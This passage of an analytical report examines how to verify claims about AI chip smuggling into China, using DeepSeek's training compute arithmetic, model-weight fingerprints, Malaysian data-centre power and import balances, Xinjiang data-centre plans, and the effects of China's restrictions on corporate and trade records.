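2.664 million × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 billion chip-seconds,

so each chip performed about

3.3 × 10^24 / 9.6 billion ≈ 340 trillion operations a second.

An H800 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the same as an H100, and half as many on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used a mixture of the two, mostly 8-bit. The calculated speed is about 17% of the 8-bit limit and 35% of the 16-bit limit, which is plausible for a large cluster, where chips spend time waiting for data from one another. If DeepSeek had claimed 300,000 chip-hours, the calculated speed would have been about 3,000 trillion operations a second, more than the chip can perform.

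An analyst who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would get over 6,000 trillion operations a second, and might wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had hidden two thirds of its chips.

The duration also fits. Dividing the hours across 2,048 chips gives 54 days, and DeepSeek said pre-training took less than two months. This check is weaker because the company could have calculated one number from the other.

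This arithmetic doesn't distinguish an H800 from an H100, but the speed of the links between chips does. DeepSeek reports 160 gigabytes a second. That is reasonable for an H800, whose links carry at most 200 in each direction, but low for an H100, whose links carry 450. The engineers also describe a lot of work to reduce traffic between chips. They could have invented the link speed, but the whole software design fits the chip they named.

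The H800s therefore go provisionally in the lawful-variant group, since DeepSeek did not give a purchase date or a seller. DeepSeek also did not disclose what other chips it had. The report's cost figure of $5.576 million assumes a rental price of $2 an hour and excludes earlier research and experiments. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) puts the final run at perhaps a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into developing a model. If it was a fifth for V3, the whole project took about 14 million chip-hours. The same 2,048 chips could have done that in nine and a half months, so even this total doesn't prove that DeepSeek had more chips.

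### The reports of smuggled Blackwell chips

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centres in countries that could buy them, and the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China after server companies had inspected the sites.

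Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* notes that the account rested on six unnamed sources. Six sources are better than one, but readers can't tell whether they saw the chips or heard about them from each other. In written testimony to a US House committee in 2025, Gregory Allen described smugglers who had fooled inspectors by copying serial numbers onto other servers. His example makes the route more believable, though it also came from The Information. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia denies claims of DeepSeek using banned Blackwell AI chips* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson's reply that the company had not seen "any substantiation or received tips" about such phantom data centres.

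A US official made a similar allegation to Reuters in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, the official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical traces of them before release. The official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official also did not disclose how the government knew, according to the Reuters story carried by ARY News, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

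DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April. Its report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has no section on computing clusters like the one in the V3 report. It says the company used Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips to test a technique for overlapping communication with computation. *DeepSeek V4*, zerofuturetech's commentary on the report, notes that DeepSeek did not explicitly name the hardware used for pre-training.

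| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Operations, by the rule of six | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training chip named | H800 | No | No |

Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as training V3. At the same speed, the 2,048 H800s used to train V3 could have done this in about 160 days, and 16 months passed between the two releases. The model's size is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips.

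DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the work on V4, but it is unclear how much. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham discuss a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. They calculate that this many chips could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later training, but they find no proof that pre-training ran on them.

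### Traces in the published weights

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the final values of their parameters, and these may contain evidence that the report lacks. In November 2026, Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The method uses the random-looking numbers that a developer fills a model with before training. A chip generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and their exact values depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Faint traces of the numbers survive training, and DePue searched for the combinations of seed and chip layout that would reproduce those traces.

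Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips, including both versions of V4. V3 matched Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H800. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Chance is very unlikely to explain the six Blackwell matches. Among the roughly 6 trillion combinations searched, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations above ordinary random variation), but the strongest match for each of the six models reached at least 49.

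This is much better evidence than the unnamed sources, because anyone with the skill can download the weights and repeat the search. But it identifies only the chip that generated the starting numbers. That step takes very little computing, so a company could in principle run it on one rented server and train the model on something else, though DeepSeek has no obvious reason to do that. Unemployment Labs treats training on Blackwell as a supported inference, and accepts that the traces don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the export rules.

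For Moonshot AI, another of the four companies, the main gap is the location of the chips. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports a US government allegation that the company both bought Blackwell systems and rented computing time from foreign clouds. Kimi K3's weights would carry the same traces whether the chips were bought or rented, although BIS did not restrict large rentals until four months later. Without the location, V4 and K3 could each belong in either the "rented abroad" group or the "unexplained" group. The official's claim about Inner Mongolia suggests that V4 belongs in the "unexplained" group.

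### Counting models by chip

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024. A narrower Epoch AI count found that only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 used Chinese chips.

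There are more exceptions now. The delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Using the rule of six, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that training took about 10^25 operations, which would take such a cluster around 33 days. Meituan also said that its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the older Ascend 910B.

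Nvidia chips still dominate, however. In Unemployment Labs' report on the newest readable models from ten Chinese developers, four developers' models matched Blackwell, five matched Hopper, and only Meituan's showed no trace of Nvidia chips. Nine out of ten is close to Epoch AI's 20 out of 22, although Epoch AI counted models rather than developers.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of chip names in Chinese research papers from 2025 and 2026. The closest substitute is the Hugging Face audit, which covers 3,876 of the site's most downloaded models from all countries. Ríos and colleagues found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of them and no usable sign of any chip for more than 40%. They grouped the hardware by manufacturer, so a model trained on a gaming card counts the same as one trained on H100s. To help find diversion, a count would need to record the exact chip, the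 date and the institution.

Even a careful count would be seriously biased, because authors choose whether to name their hardware. Companies have good reason to advertise training on Huawei chips and to hide using smuggled Blackwells. Ferreira reports that Moonshot allegedly got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls, so disclosure could cause trouble with both governments. As more authors stop naming restricted chips, the number of suspicious papers will fall even if the number of chips doesn't, and Chinese chips will account for a larger share of the models whose hardware is disclosed.

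Leaving the hardware out of a paper isn't evidence of smuggling, since many developers with nothing to hide do the same. State-owned China Telecom didn't name its chips even when it was boasting about them. According to Tom's Hardware's *State-owned China Telecom has trained domestic AI LLMs using homegrown chips*, the company said only that they were domestic, and observers inferred from its earlier announcements that they were Huawei's.

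Job adverts can fill part of the gap, because a company has to tell applicants what they will work on. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, and concludes that Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. A requirement for experience with features found only in Blackwell chips would be a better lead than a requirement for CUDA experience, which could refer to lawful H800s. Even then, the applicant might be using those chips remotely in a data centre in Malaysia.

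## Checking data-centre capacity and power against chip imports

A server that stays in Malaysia needs somewhere to run. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so thousands of them need large buildings, cooling equipment and a strong grid connection, all of which are much harder to hide than the servers. If a country imports far more chips than its data centres can power, some of them must be in storage or abroad. The balance test puts this as an equation:

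chips imported = chips installed + chips in storage + chips re-exported.

Analysts usually estimate chip imports from customs data and installed chips from data-centre capacity. If a country has too little capacity for the chips it imported, some of them aren't running there, but ample capacity doesn't show that they all are. According to Fortune, Malaysia's trade minister said that the US government wanted servers to go where they were supposed to and not "suddenly move to another ship".

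The test is clearest when applied to a single company. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a company that lacked the capacity to store or use them, according to a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI. At $300,000 to $400,000 per server, the buyer would have needed roughly 80 to 110 megawatts (MW) to run them all. Anyone who knew the size of the orders could have asked whether the buyer had a data centre with that much power. Nvidia's counts at Megaspeed's sites can similarly be compared with that company's imports.

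### Measuring a data centre from outside

| Source | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling units, generators, substations | Equipment may be idle |
| Thermal images from drones | Heat leaving the site, a sign that it is running | Someone has to fly nearby |
| Planning and environmental filings | Planned buildings, backup generators, water use | Plans change, and many authorities don't publish them |
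| Grid connections | The most power a site may draw | Many sites draw far less |
| Utilities' load figures | Power in use | Often a national total for all kinds of data centre |
| Operators' statements | Capacity in service, occasionally chips | The operator chooses what to disclose |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates the capacity of large AI data centres. To tell them apart from warehouses, the group looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables showing.

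Cooling is the most useful of the three because nearly all the electricity that a server uses becomes heat. Epoch AI measures the fans and the units, estimates each unit's capacity from manufacturers' specifications, and calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to servers and network equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 gives the power the whole site needs.

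At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost the same figure. Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It also once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), an implausible amount for that building.

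A substation's capacity limits how much power a data centre can draw. If the substation has three 100 MW transformers and one is a spare, the site can draw about 200 MW. The owner may have sized the substation for buildings that don't exist yet, so it's best to compare this figure with the site's cooling capacity.

The last step converts power into chips. Epoch AI adds 14% to the servers' power for other IT equipment. A building with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about

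100,000 kW / (1.25 kW per chip × 1.14) ≈ 70,000 H100s.

This is the number of chips that would fit, so using it as the number installed would make the balance test circular. For example, Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) profiles a campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. It estimates that IT power there grew from 50 MW at the end of 2024 to 240 MW in January 2026 and 473 MW in October, and gives the campus 584,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI lists the chips' owner as unknown and infers their number and type mostly from the site's power and from what was on sale at the time, so its chip estimate would be the same if half the racks were empty. The October figure also assumes that buildings still unfinished in April would take three months to complete and three more to reach full capacity.

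### One month of imports in megawatts

Taiwan's reported computer exports to Malaysia reached $2.74 billion in April 2025. Suppose all of that was eight-chip servers at $300,000 to $400,000 each. The upper price matches the Malaysian broker's $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, also reported by Quartz. The number of servers is then between

$2.74 billion / $400,000 ≈ 6,900 and $2.74 billion / $300,000 ≈ 9,100.

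With 30% added for cooling and electrical losses, each server needs 13 kilowatts, so the month's imports would need about 90 to 120 megawatts.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | Servers | Power needed, MW |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers at $400,000 | 6,900 | 90 |
| H100 servers at $300,000 | 9,100 | 120 |
| H100 servers at $250,000 | 11,000 | 140 |
| Blackwell servers at $550,000, drawing 14 kilowatts | 5,000 | 90 |
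| Only half the value is AI servers, at $400,000 each | 3,400 | 45 |
| $26 billion of equipment per gigawatt of IT power | – | 135 |

The $250,000 price comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which prices 16 H100s at about $500,000. The last row uses Epoch AI's average cost for servers and networks.

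An analyst can estimate the power without knowing the chip model, because Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. Blackwell servers, for example, cost more but also draw more power. The number of chips does depend on the model, and would range from 40,000 to 88,000 in the rows with only AI servers. The share of AI servers in the customs total affects the power estimate more than the chip model does, but the public figures don't give that share.

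### Comparing the result with Malaysia's data centres

AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from a regional economic research office, puts the country's capacity at 505 MW in 2024, including 397 MW in Johor and 107 MW in the Klang Valley around Kuala Lumpur. By the end of 2025 the national total was between 860 MW and 1 GW. Malaysia added roughly 350 to 500 MW in a year, and April's imports would have needed about a fifth to a third of that new capacity. The country could have had room for one such month of imports, but a full year at that rate would have needed two to four times the capacity that opened.

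Estimates of Johor's data-centre capacity vary. *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) gives Cushman & Wakefield's figure of 1,110 MW in operation in the first half of 2026. EdgeProp's *Johor leads Asia Pacific data centre pipeline* gives the same figure from Knight Frank, another property consultancy, so the two firms may have used the same data. A third firm, JLL, counted only 574 MW added in five years around Johor Bahru, the state capital, according to Ong's *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*. The firms may draw the area's boundary differently or count buildings at different stages.

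Measuring electricity use avoids some of these problems. Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the main utility in peninsular Malaysia, reports how much power its data-centre customers draw. The figures below come from The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024), Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand* and The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). The late-2025 figure is calculated from the 24% growth in the following quarter.

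| Date | Data-centre load, MW |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | 190 |
| September 2024 | 248 |
| March 2025 | 485 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About 850 |
| March 2026 | 1,054 |

TrendForce put server imports for January to April 2025 at $6.45 billion, and those servers would need 210 to 280 MW. The load rose by about 365 MW between March and the end of 2025, or roughly 40 MW a month. If all of these servers had been running by the end of July, they would have needed 50 to 120 MW more than the load had grown by then. This gap doesn't by itself show that servers are missing, because it mostly disappears if the servers averaged 70% of their maximum draw, and disappears completely if buyers took until December to install them.

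If Malaysia imported another $1 billion of servers a month from May to December, those servers would need a further 260 to 350 MW. That would bring the total to 470 to 630 MW, close to the 569 MW by which the load grew in the year to March 2026. Whether Malaysia appears to have enough capacity therefore depends on the installation delay and on several months of imports missing from the published series.

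The load can also change for reasons unrelated to chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reports that data centres' share of electricity use reached 9.3% in one week of August, compared with an average of 7% for the year. The head of the Energy Commission attributed this to cooling in hot weather. An analyst who attributed the increase to new servers would have overestimated the number of chips installed.

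Some of the servers may have been re-exported. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. However, AMRO notes that Supermicro and the Taiwanese company Wiwynn make server racks in Malaysia. Ordinary racks from these factories that reached China through Singapore would also widen the gap, because countries generally record imports by country of origin.

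Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggled AI servers, they would have needed only 105 to 140 MW. A national power estimate isn't precise enough to show that they were missing. With an error of up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true figure behind an estimate of 850 MW could be anywhere from about 610 to 1,190 MW.

### Plans for 115,000 chips in China's western deserts

Analysts can also look for Chinese data centres that would need more restricted chips than China could lawfully have. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres.

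Bloomberg started with the investment approvals that local authorities in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai gave to 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. The project plans named H100s or H200s. Reporters then used tenders and company filings to see which projects had advanced. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* adds that Bloomberg confirmed a construction site outside Yiwu, in the Xinjiang desert.

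Asia Business Daily's headline overstates the evidence, because neither an official approval nor a construction site shows that a data centre's owner has the chips. The energy company Nyocor, for example, planned to start with 250 H100 servers, or 2,000 chips, but The Decoder notes that the project documents did not explain how any of the operators would get the hardware. A developer that wants land and cheap electricity also has a reason to propose a bigger and more advanced data centre than it can equip.

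US officials doubted that China could obtain the 115,000 restricted Nvidia GPUs planned for 39 data centres. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports an official estimate of about 25,000 restricted chips in the country. People familiar with US investigations had not heard of the projects or of a smuggling network large enough to supply them, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. Nvidia argued that building data centres from smuggled chips made little technical or economic sense.

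The official estimate now looks too low. Epoch AI's range for 2024 alone starts at 66,000 smuggled chips, and its median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 466,000. Smugglers could therefore have supplied these projects with 115,000 chips, but that would be about a quarter of all the chips Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China.

The largest plan was to put 80,500 chips, about 70% of the total, in one compound in Xinjiang. They would fill about 10,000 servers and need around 130 MW. Satellite images of the finished compound could test this plan. If they showed cooling for only 20 MW, the operator could not be running all the planned chips there. Enough cooling for 130 MW would not prove that the chips were imported, since they might be Chinese. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power that Epoch AI believes uses Huawei's Ascend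 chips.

### Small sites, idle halls, waiting chips and other tenants

Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and many of the sites it misses are smaller than 100 MW. In 2024 the Klang Valley had 37 data centres averaging about 3 MW. A data centre that size could run more than 200 AI servers, worth $60 million to $80 million, without standing out in a satellite image. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess, such as Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

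Idle halls cause the opposite error, because their unused capacity appears to account for imported chips. According to Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026*, the 36 operating data centres had a planned supply of about 4.5 GW but were using less than a quarter of it. The Star's *Data centres continue to power TNB prospects* (2025) reports that TNB connected three data centres with a combined maximum demand of 740 MW in the second quarter of 2025. In principle, that was enough for six to eight months of imports at April's rate, but new sites can take a long time to fill. In late 2024, TNB's management expected data centres to use 60–70% of connected capacity by the end of the year. The following March, the load was still less than 30% of the 1.7 GW already connected at the time of the forecast.

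Johor's data-centre vacancy rate of 0.7% measures space without a tenant, so it doesn't show whether the halls are full of servers. A company can rent a hall months before its servers arrive, or rent one only to satisfy an inspector.

Servers can also arrive before a data centre has power. The Star's *TNB's RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026) reports that TNB has cut the wait for a grid connection from 36 months to as little as 12. Even 12 months is much longer than the three months Epoch AI assumes between a chip's sale and its use. A buyer who rushed to import servers before the May 2025 rule deadline may have needed to store them. Stored servers give off no heat and fit in an ordinary warehouse, so satellite images are little help in finding them.

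In shared buildings, the operator provides space and power while tenants bring their own servers. ISEAS's *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* finds that a lot of computing for Chinese customers takes place in these buildings, perhaps enough for Chinese use of Malaysia's data centres to rival American use. If a company imports 5,000 servers and rents space in a 100 MW building, the building is large enough for all of them, but other tenants may already be using most of it. An investigator would need the company's lease or electricity bills to know how much of the building's capacity the company has.

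Counting the servers and checking their serial numbers would avoid most of these problems, but the count would be reliable only for the day of the visit. Smugglers can move the chips afterwards, as Bloomberg relayed in the DeepSeek case.

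## Working with China's limits on access to corporate and trade data

Ownership searches, tender counts and mirror-trade comparisons all depend partly on Chinese records, and since 2021 people outside China have lost access to some of them. The main commercial company databases are closed to most foreign users, but in 2026 researchers could still find military requests for Nvidia chips, and China was still publishing monthly trade figures.

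### Laws, company decisions and missing pages

China's laws provide a general basis for the restrictions but don't specify which websites to close. The Data Security Law dates from 2021, and according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), the internet regulator began requiring reviews of major data exports in September 2022. A revised counter-espionage law in April 2023 broadened the definition of spying. But Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, found no public legal or policy document that mentions geo-blocking (refusing visitors based on the country they connect from).

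The Chinese government's main stated reason for limiting access is secrecy. In 2022 China's cabinet told officials to prevent leaks of state secrets through "data aggregation", in which someone combines facts that are harmless on their own. Outsiders trace chips in much the same way. Officials also cite cyberattacks and personal privacy. One local website in Zhejiang shows foreign visitors a message that their address has been blocked over a suspected attack, even if that address has never contacted the site before. US government and military websites also block users in China.

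Data companies also restricted access from abroad. In April 2023, the company database Qichacha began asking users for a Chinese phone number, and its rival Tianyancha was accessible only to users in mainland China. Wind, a financial data provider, closed its company registry data to overseas users at about the same time, although more than ten of them told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that they could still use its other data. A Wind salesperson blamed the law on cross-border data, according to a news story carried by WMBD Radio. It is unclear whether a regulator asked for the restriction or Wind was being cautious. Another database, Aiqicha, still blocked foreign users in November 2025, citing "relevant laws and regulations" without naming any. The academic database CNKI restricted foreign access in 2023, and in that case the regulator gave a cybersecurity review as the reason.

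In November 2025, Brussee tested all 13,508 Chinese government websites. About 91% opened from Shanghai, but fewer than half opened from most places abroad. Roughly 8% explicitly blocked foreign visitors, and Brussee estimates that the true share of deliberate blocking could be about 10%. About 39% timed out. These failures were concentrated in remote areas, so poor connections are the probable cause. Saying that China blocks half of its government websites would therefore overstate deliberate blocking about fivefold.

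*The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024) reports an earlier test that found only 26% of official sites unavailable. That test covered 517 popular sites, so the difference between the two results doesn't show that access got worse.

Brussee and von Carnap also found that Chinese courts published 63% fewer judgments in 2022 than in 2020. Of the 3,863 links to official documents from 2021 that they checked, 22% no longer worked by July 2023. Only 2% led to documents missing from websites that otherwise still worked, so most of the failures probably came from redesigned or broken sites.

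There is less evidence of a decline in the detail of China's customs data. Air Freight News' *China trade data delayed without reason from customs authority* reported that China once postponed its monthly figures without explanation, but a delay doesn't make the data less detailed. *China USD*, a catalogue from the data vendor CEIC, lists Chinese trade by country up to March 2026. Epoch AI used China's recorded server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, so figures by product and country were available for those years.

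| Record | Method affected | Known loss |
|---|---|---|
| Company databases | Tracing a buyer's Chinese owners | No measurement; a search may stop at the first mainland company |
| CNKI | Searching papers for chip names | No measurement; papers on international sites remain available |
| Official websites | Finding tenders and data-centre approvals | 8–10% of sites block foreigners; about 39% time out |
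| Court judgments | Learning who controlled a company | 63% fewer published, 2020 to 2022 |
| Customs totals | Mirror-trade analysis | No clear loss |

Brussee's figures count websites, not documents, and don't cover the military's procurement portal or universities' own sites, so they can't be converted into a percentage of missing tenders.

### Hong Kong's registers

Hong Kong's company register is still open, but it reveals less about individuals than it used to. Low reported that since November 2021, users have had to choose one of 11 purposes for a search, none of which directly covers journalism. The Hong Kong Journalists Association told Hong Kong Free Press (2021) that this could create legal risks for reporters.

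The register also withholds directors' home addresses and full identity numbers from documents filed since 24 October 2022 (Mok, 2022, *Phase 2 of the New Inspection Regime*). Since 27 December 2023, people have been able to apply to have these details hidden in older filings too (China Briefing, *New Inspection Regime for Hong Kong Companies*). Hong Kong's privacy commissioner defended the changes, pointing out that the United Kingdom and Singapore also let directors keep their home addresses private (PCPD, *Companies Register's New Inspection Regime*).

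An investigator can still see who a company's directors and shareholders are. Showing that two directors with the same name are the same person is harder. A shared home address used to be good evidence, but now the investigator may have only part of an identity number to compare.

Property records may also become harder to use. A Hong Kong Free Press story quoted in *What's there to hide?* (biglychee, 2026) describes new rules that allow land searches for nine purposes, which do not include news reporting. A reporter could apply on grounds of "public interest", but the Land Registrar would decide each case.

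A planned change in Hong Kong would give investigators slightly more information. The government has proposed that companies report their controllers and nominees to the registry, starting around mid-2028 (Hong Kong Government, *Government launches public consultation on enhancing beneficial ownership transparency*, 2026). Companies currently keep their own lists of controllers and show them to law enforcement on demand. The public would see only whether a director or shareholder is a nominee, according to Pycraft (*Hong Kong beneficial ownership consultation 2026*, 2026). Singapore already has a similar rule.

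### What a fall in Nvidia tenders can mean

Suppose an analyst finds 120 Chinese tenders naming Nvidia in one year and 48 a few years later, a fall of 60%. The number found depends on three things:

tenders found = purchases × share with a readable notice × share of those notices naming Nvidia.

If Chinese organizations made 200 purchases of Nvidia hardware in the first year, 80% had a notice the analyst could read, and 75% of those notices named Nvidia, the analyst would count 120 notices naming Nvidia. Several changes would produce the later figure.

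| What changed | Purchases | Readable notice | Names Nvidia | Tenders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 80% | 75% | 120 |
| Fewer purchases | 80 | 80% | 75% | 48 |
| Vaguer wording | 200 | 80% | 30% | 48 |
| Fewer readable notices | 200 | 32% | 75% | 48 |
| Some of each | 160 | 60% | 50% | 48 |
| More purchases, but better hidden | 250 | 48% | 40% | 48 |

In the last row, purchases rose by 25% while the tenders that the analyst could find fell by 60%.

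Counting other tenders helps to separate these explanations. If all server tenders on the same websites fell from 1,000 to about 400, missing notices would explain the whole drop. If the total held steady but fewer tenders named any brand, the wording probably changed. The analyst could then look for requirements that fit an Nvidia chip, such as 141 GB of memory for an H200. If tenders still named brands but more of them named Huawei, buyers may have switched to Huawei chips.

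Serial numbers can reveal missing notices more directly. Brussee and von Carnap used gaps in the numbering of Chinese policy documents to estimate how many the government had withheld. The same method could work for a university that numbers its purchases in order. If an analyst can read notices for 160 of the university's 200 project numbers in one year and 64 of 200 in a later year, the readable share has fallen from 80% to 32%. Some of the missing numbers may belong to cancelled projects, so the analyst should also check whether the university skipped numbers before the restrictions.

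Missing notices also distort comparisons between buyers. Suppose civilian and military-linked universities each bought 100 servers, but the analyst can read 90 of the civilian notices and only 30 of the military-linked ones. Military-linked universities would appear to have made 25% of the purchases, when they made half. Collecting more notices from the same open websites wouldn't fix this.

The analyst's location can cause a similar problem. Anhui province has blocked foreign visitors from many of its official websites since October 2022. An analyst working abroad might find few Anhui tenders and conclude that the province buys few chips, even though its capital, Hefei, is a major centre for AI.

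### Substitutes and what they cost

Saving pages early takes little effort and protects against changes as well as deletions. At least three local governments in Xinjiang removed population reports and later republished them without the sensitive parts, so a working link doesn't prove that a document is unchanged. A dated copy preserves the original, but researchers tend to save only what already looks interesting. If they save every tender for an H100 and none for ordinary servers, they can't later make the comparisons that would explain a fall in H100 tenders. Automatic archives are less selective but may be blocked too. Brussee used the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, to date Anhui's blocking, which suggests that the archive had itself been refused access.

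Connecting from a different location can restore access to some websites. About 66% of official sites opened from Hong Kong, compared with 47% from the Netherlands, a difference of roughly 2,700 sites. Virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be somewhere else, can sometimes provide a mainland connection, but Brussee warns that the services that offer one may not be secure or reliable. Brussee and von Carnap also think the revised counter-espionage law may be aimed at people who find workarounds.

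Partner countries' trade statistics are outside China's control, but for smuggled chips they are less reliable than Chinese import data, because the exporter has more reason to lie than the importer. Malaysia's recorded server exports to China in 2024 and 2025 came to only about 16% of the imports that China recorded. Without the Chinese figure, an analyst would have seen no gap to investigate. Partner countries' data would therefore not fully make up for the loss of detailed Chinese import data.

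Commercial collectors save tenders on a scale that few researchers can match. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on more than 850,000 military procurement records since 2020. Its search for two Chinese words meaning "smart" or "intelligent" found 1,617 tenders. CSET found 2,857 AI-related military award notices from 2023 and 2024 alone. The two searches used different terms and counted different kinds of notice, so comparing their totals is a poor way to judge whether military demand rose. A collector's coverage can also change over time. If it adds 20 military websites in 2025, its customers may see a surge in tenders even if the military issued no more than before. Buyers of such data should ask which sites it covers and when the collector added each one.

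Hong Kong and Singapore filings can replace part of a Chinese ownership search, but only for groups with a company or stock-market listing there. A search for direct parents in Hong Kong would have found nothing for almost three quarters of the chip companies in Datenna's ownership study. These filings therefore over-represent groups that raise money or trade abroad, and an analyst who relies on them may overestimate how international Chinese chip buyers are. Hong Kong filings may also be least informative about the companies that matter most, those evading export controls. USCC's *Hong Kong*, a chapter by a US congressional commission, describes the city as a hub for such evasion, and the companies involved have good reason to disclose as little as possible.

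### Risks to people in China

Asking someone in China to look up a company moves the risk to that person. Qichacha requires a Chinese phone number, which the authorities can link to its owner's identity card. If a friend in Shanghai opens an account and searches for 40 suspected chip buyers, the searches may be recorded under the friend's name. The friend could face an espionage investigation, while a researcher in Washington who did the same searches might lose an account.

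A helper may also struggle to judge which documents are safe. In China, information related to national security can count as a state secret even if it isn't labeled as one. A public tender from a military unit might seem harmless until someone combines it with a supplier's address and a shipping record. In spring 2023, the authorities targeted the local offices of three consultancies, Bain & Co., Mintz Group and Capvision, according to BNN Bloomberg. Evidently, even legitimate firms with lawyers were not safe, and an individual has much less protection.

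Researchers can reduce the danger to contacts in China by searching from abroad whenever they can and not asking contacts for documents they wouldn't otherwise handle. They should also remove account names, phone numbers and watermarks from screenshots before publishing them. Changing a source's name isn't enough if only a few people could have taken a published photograph. Researchers may have to withhold some findings, which leaves the public record incomplete to an extent that readers can't measure.

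### Does publishing a method close the source?

In 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies, including CSET's study of military purchases of AI chips, had helped prompt China's restrictions. Schneider and Zhang (2023) quote the newspaper as saying that the campaign to restrict databases began in earnest after reports based on public information alarmed senior officials. CSET confirmed to the Taipei Times that it had learned of changes to its CNKI access that March, but said that it had no insight into the cause and that the disruption "will not discourage us from doing our work".

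The newspaper's account is plausible, given the government's concern about data aggregation, but publicity can't explain all the losses. Court judgments began to disappear in 2021, before CSET published its chip study in 2022. The military procurement records used in that study also remained available, and McFaul and Bresnick still found hundreds of military requests for American-designed AI hardware from 2023 to 2026. The military needs suppliers to see its tenders, which probably protects these records better than researchers' silence would, but buyers can still leave out the word "Nvidia".

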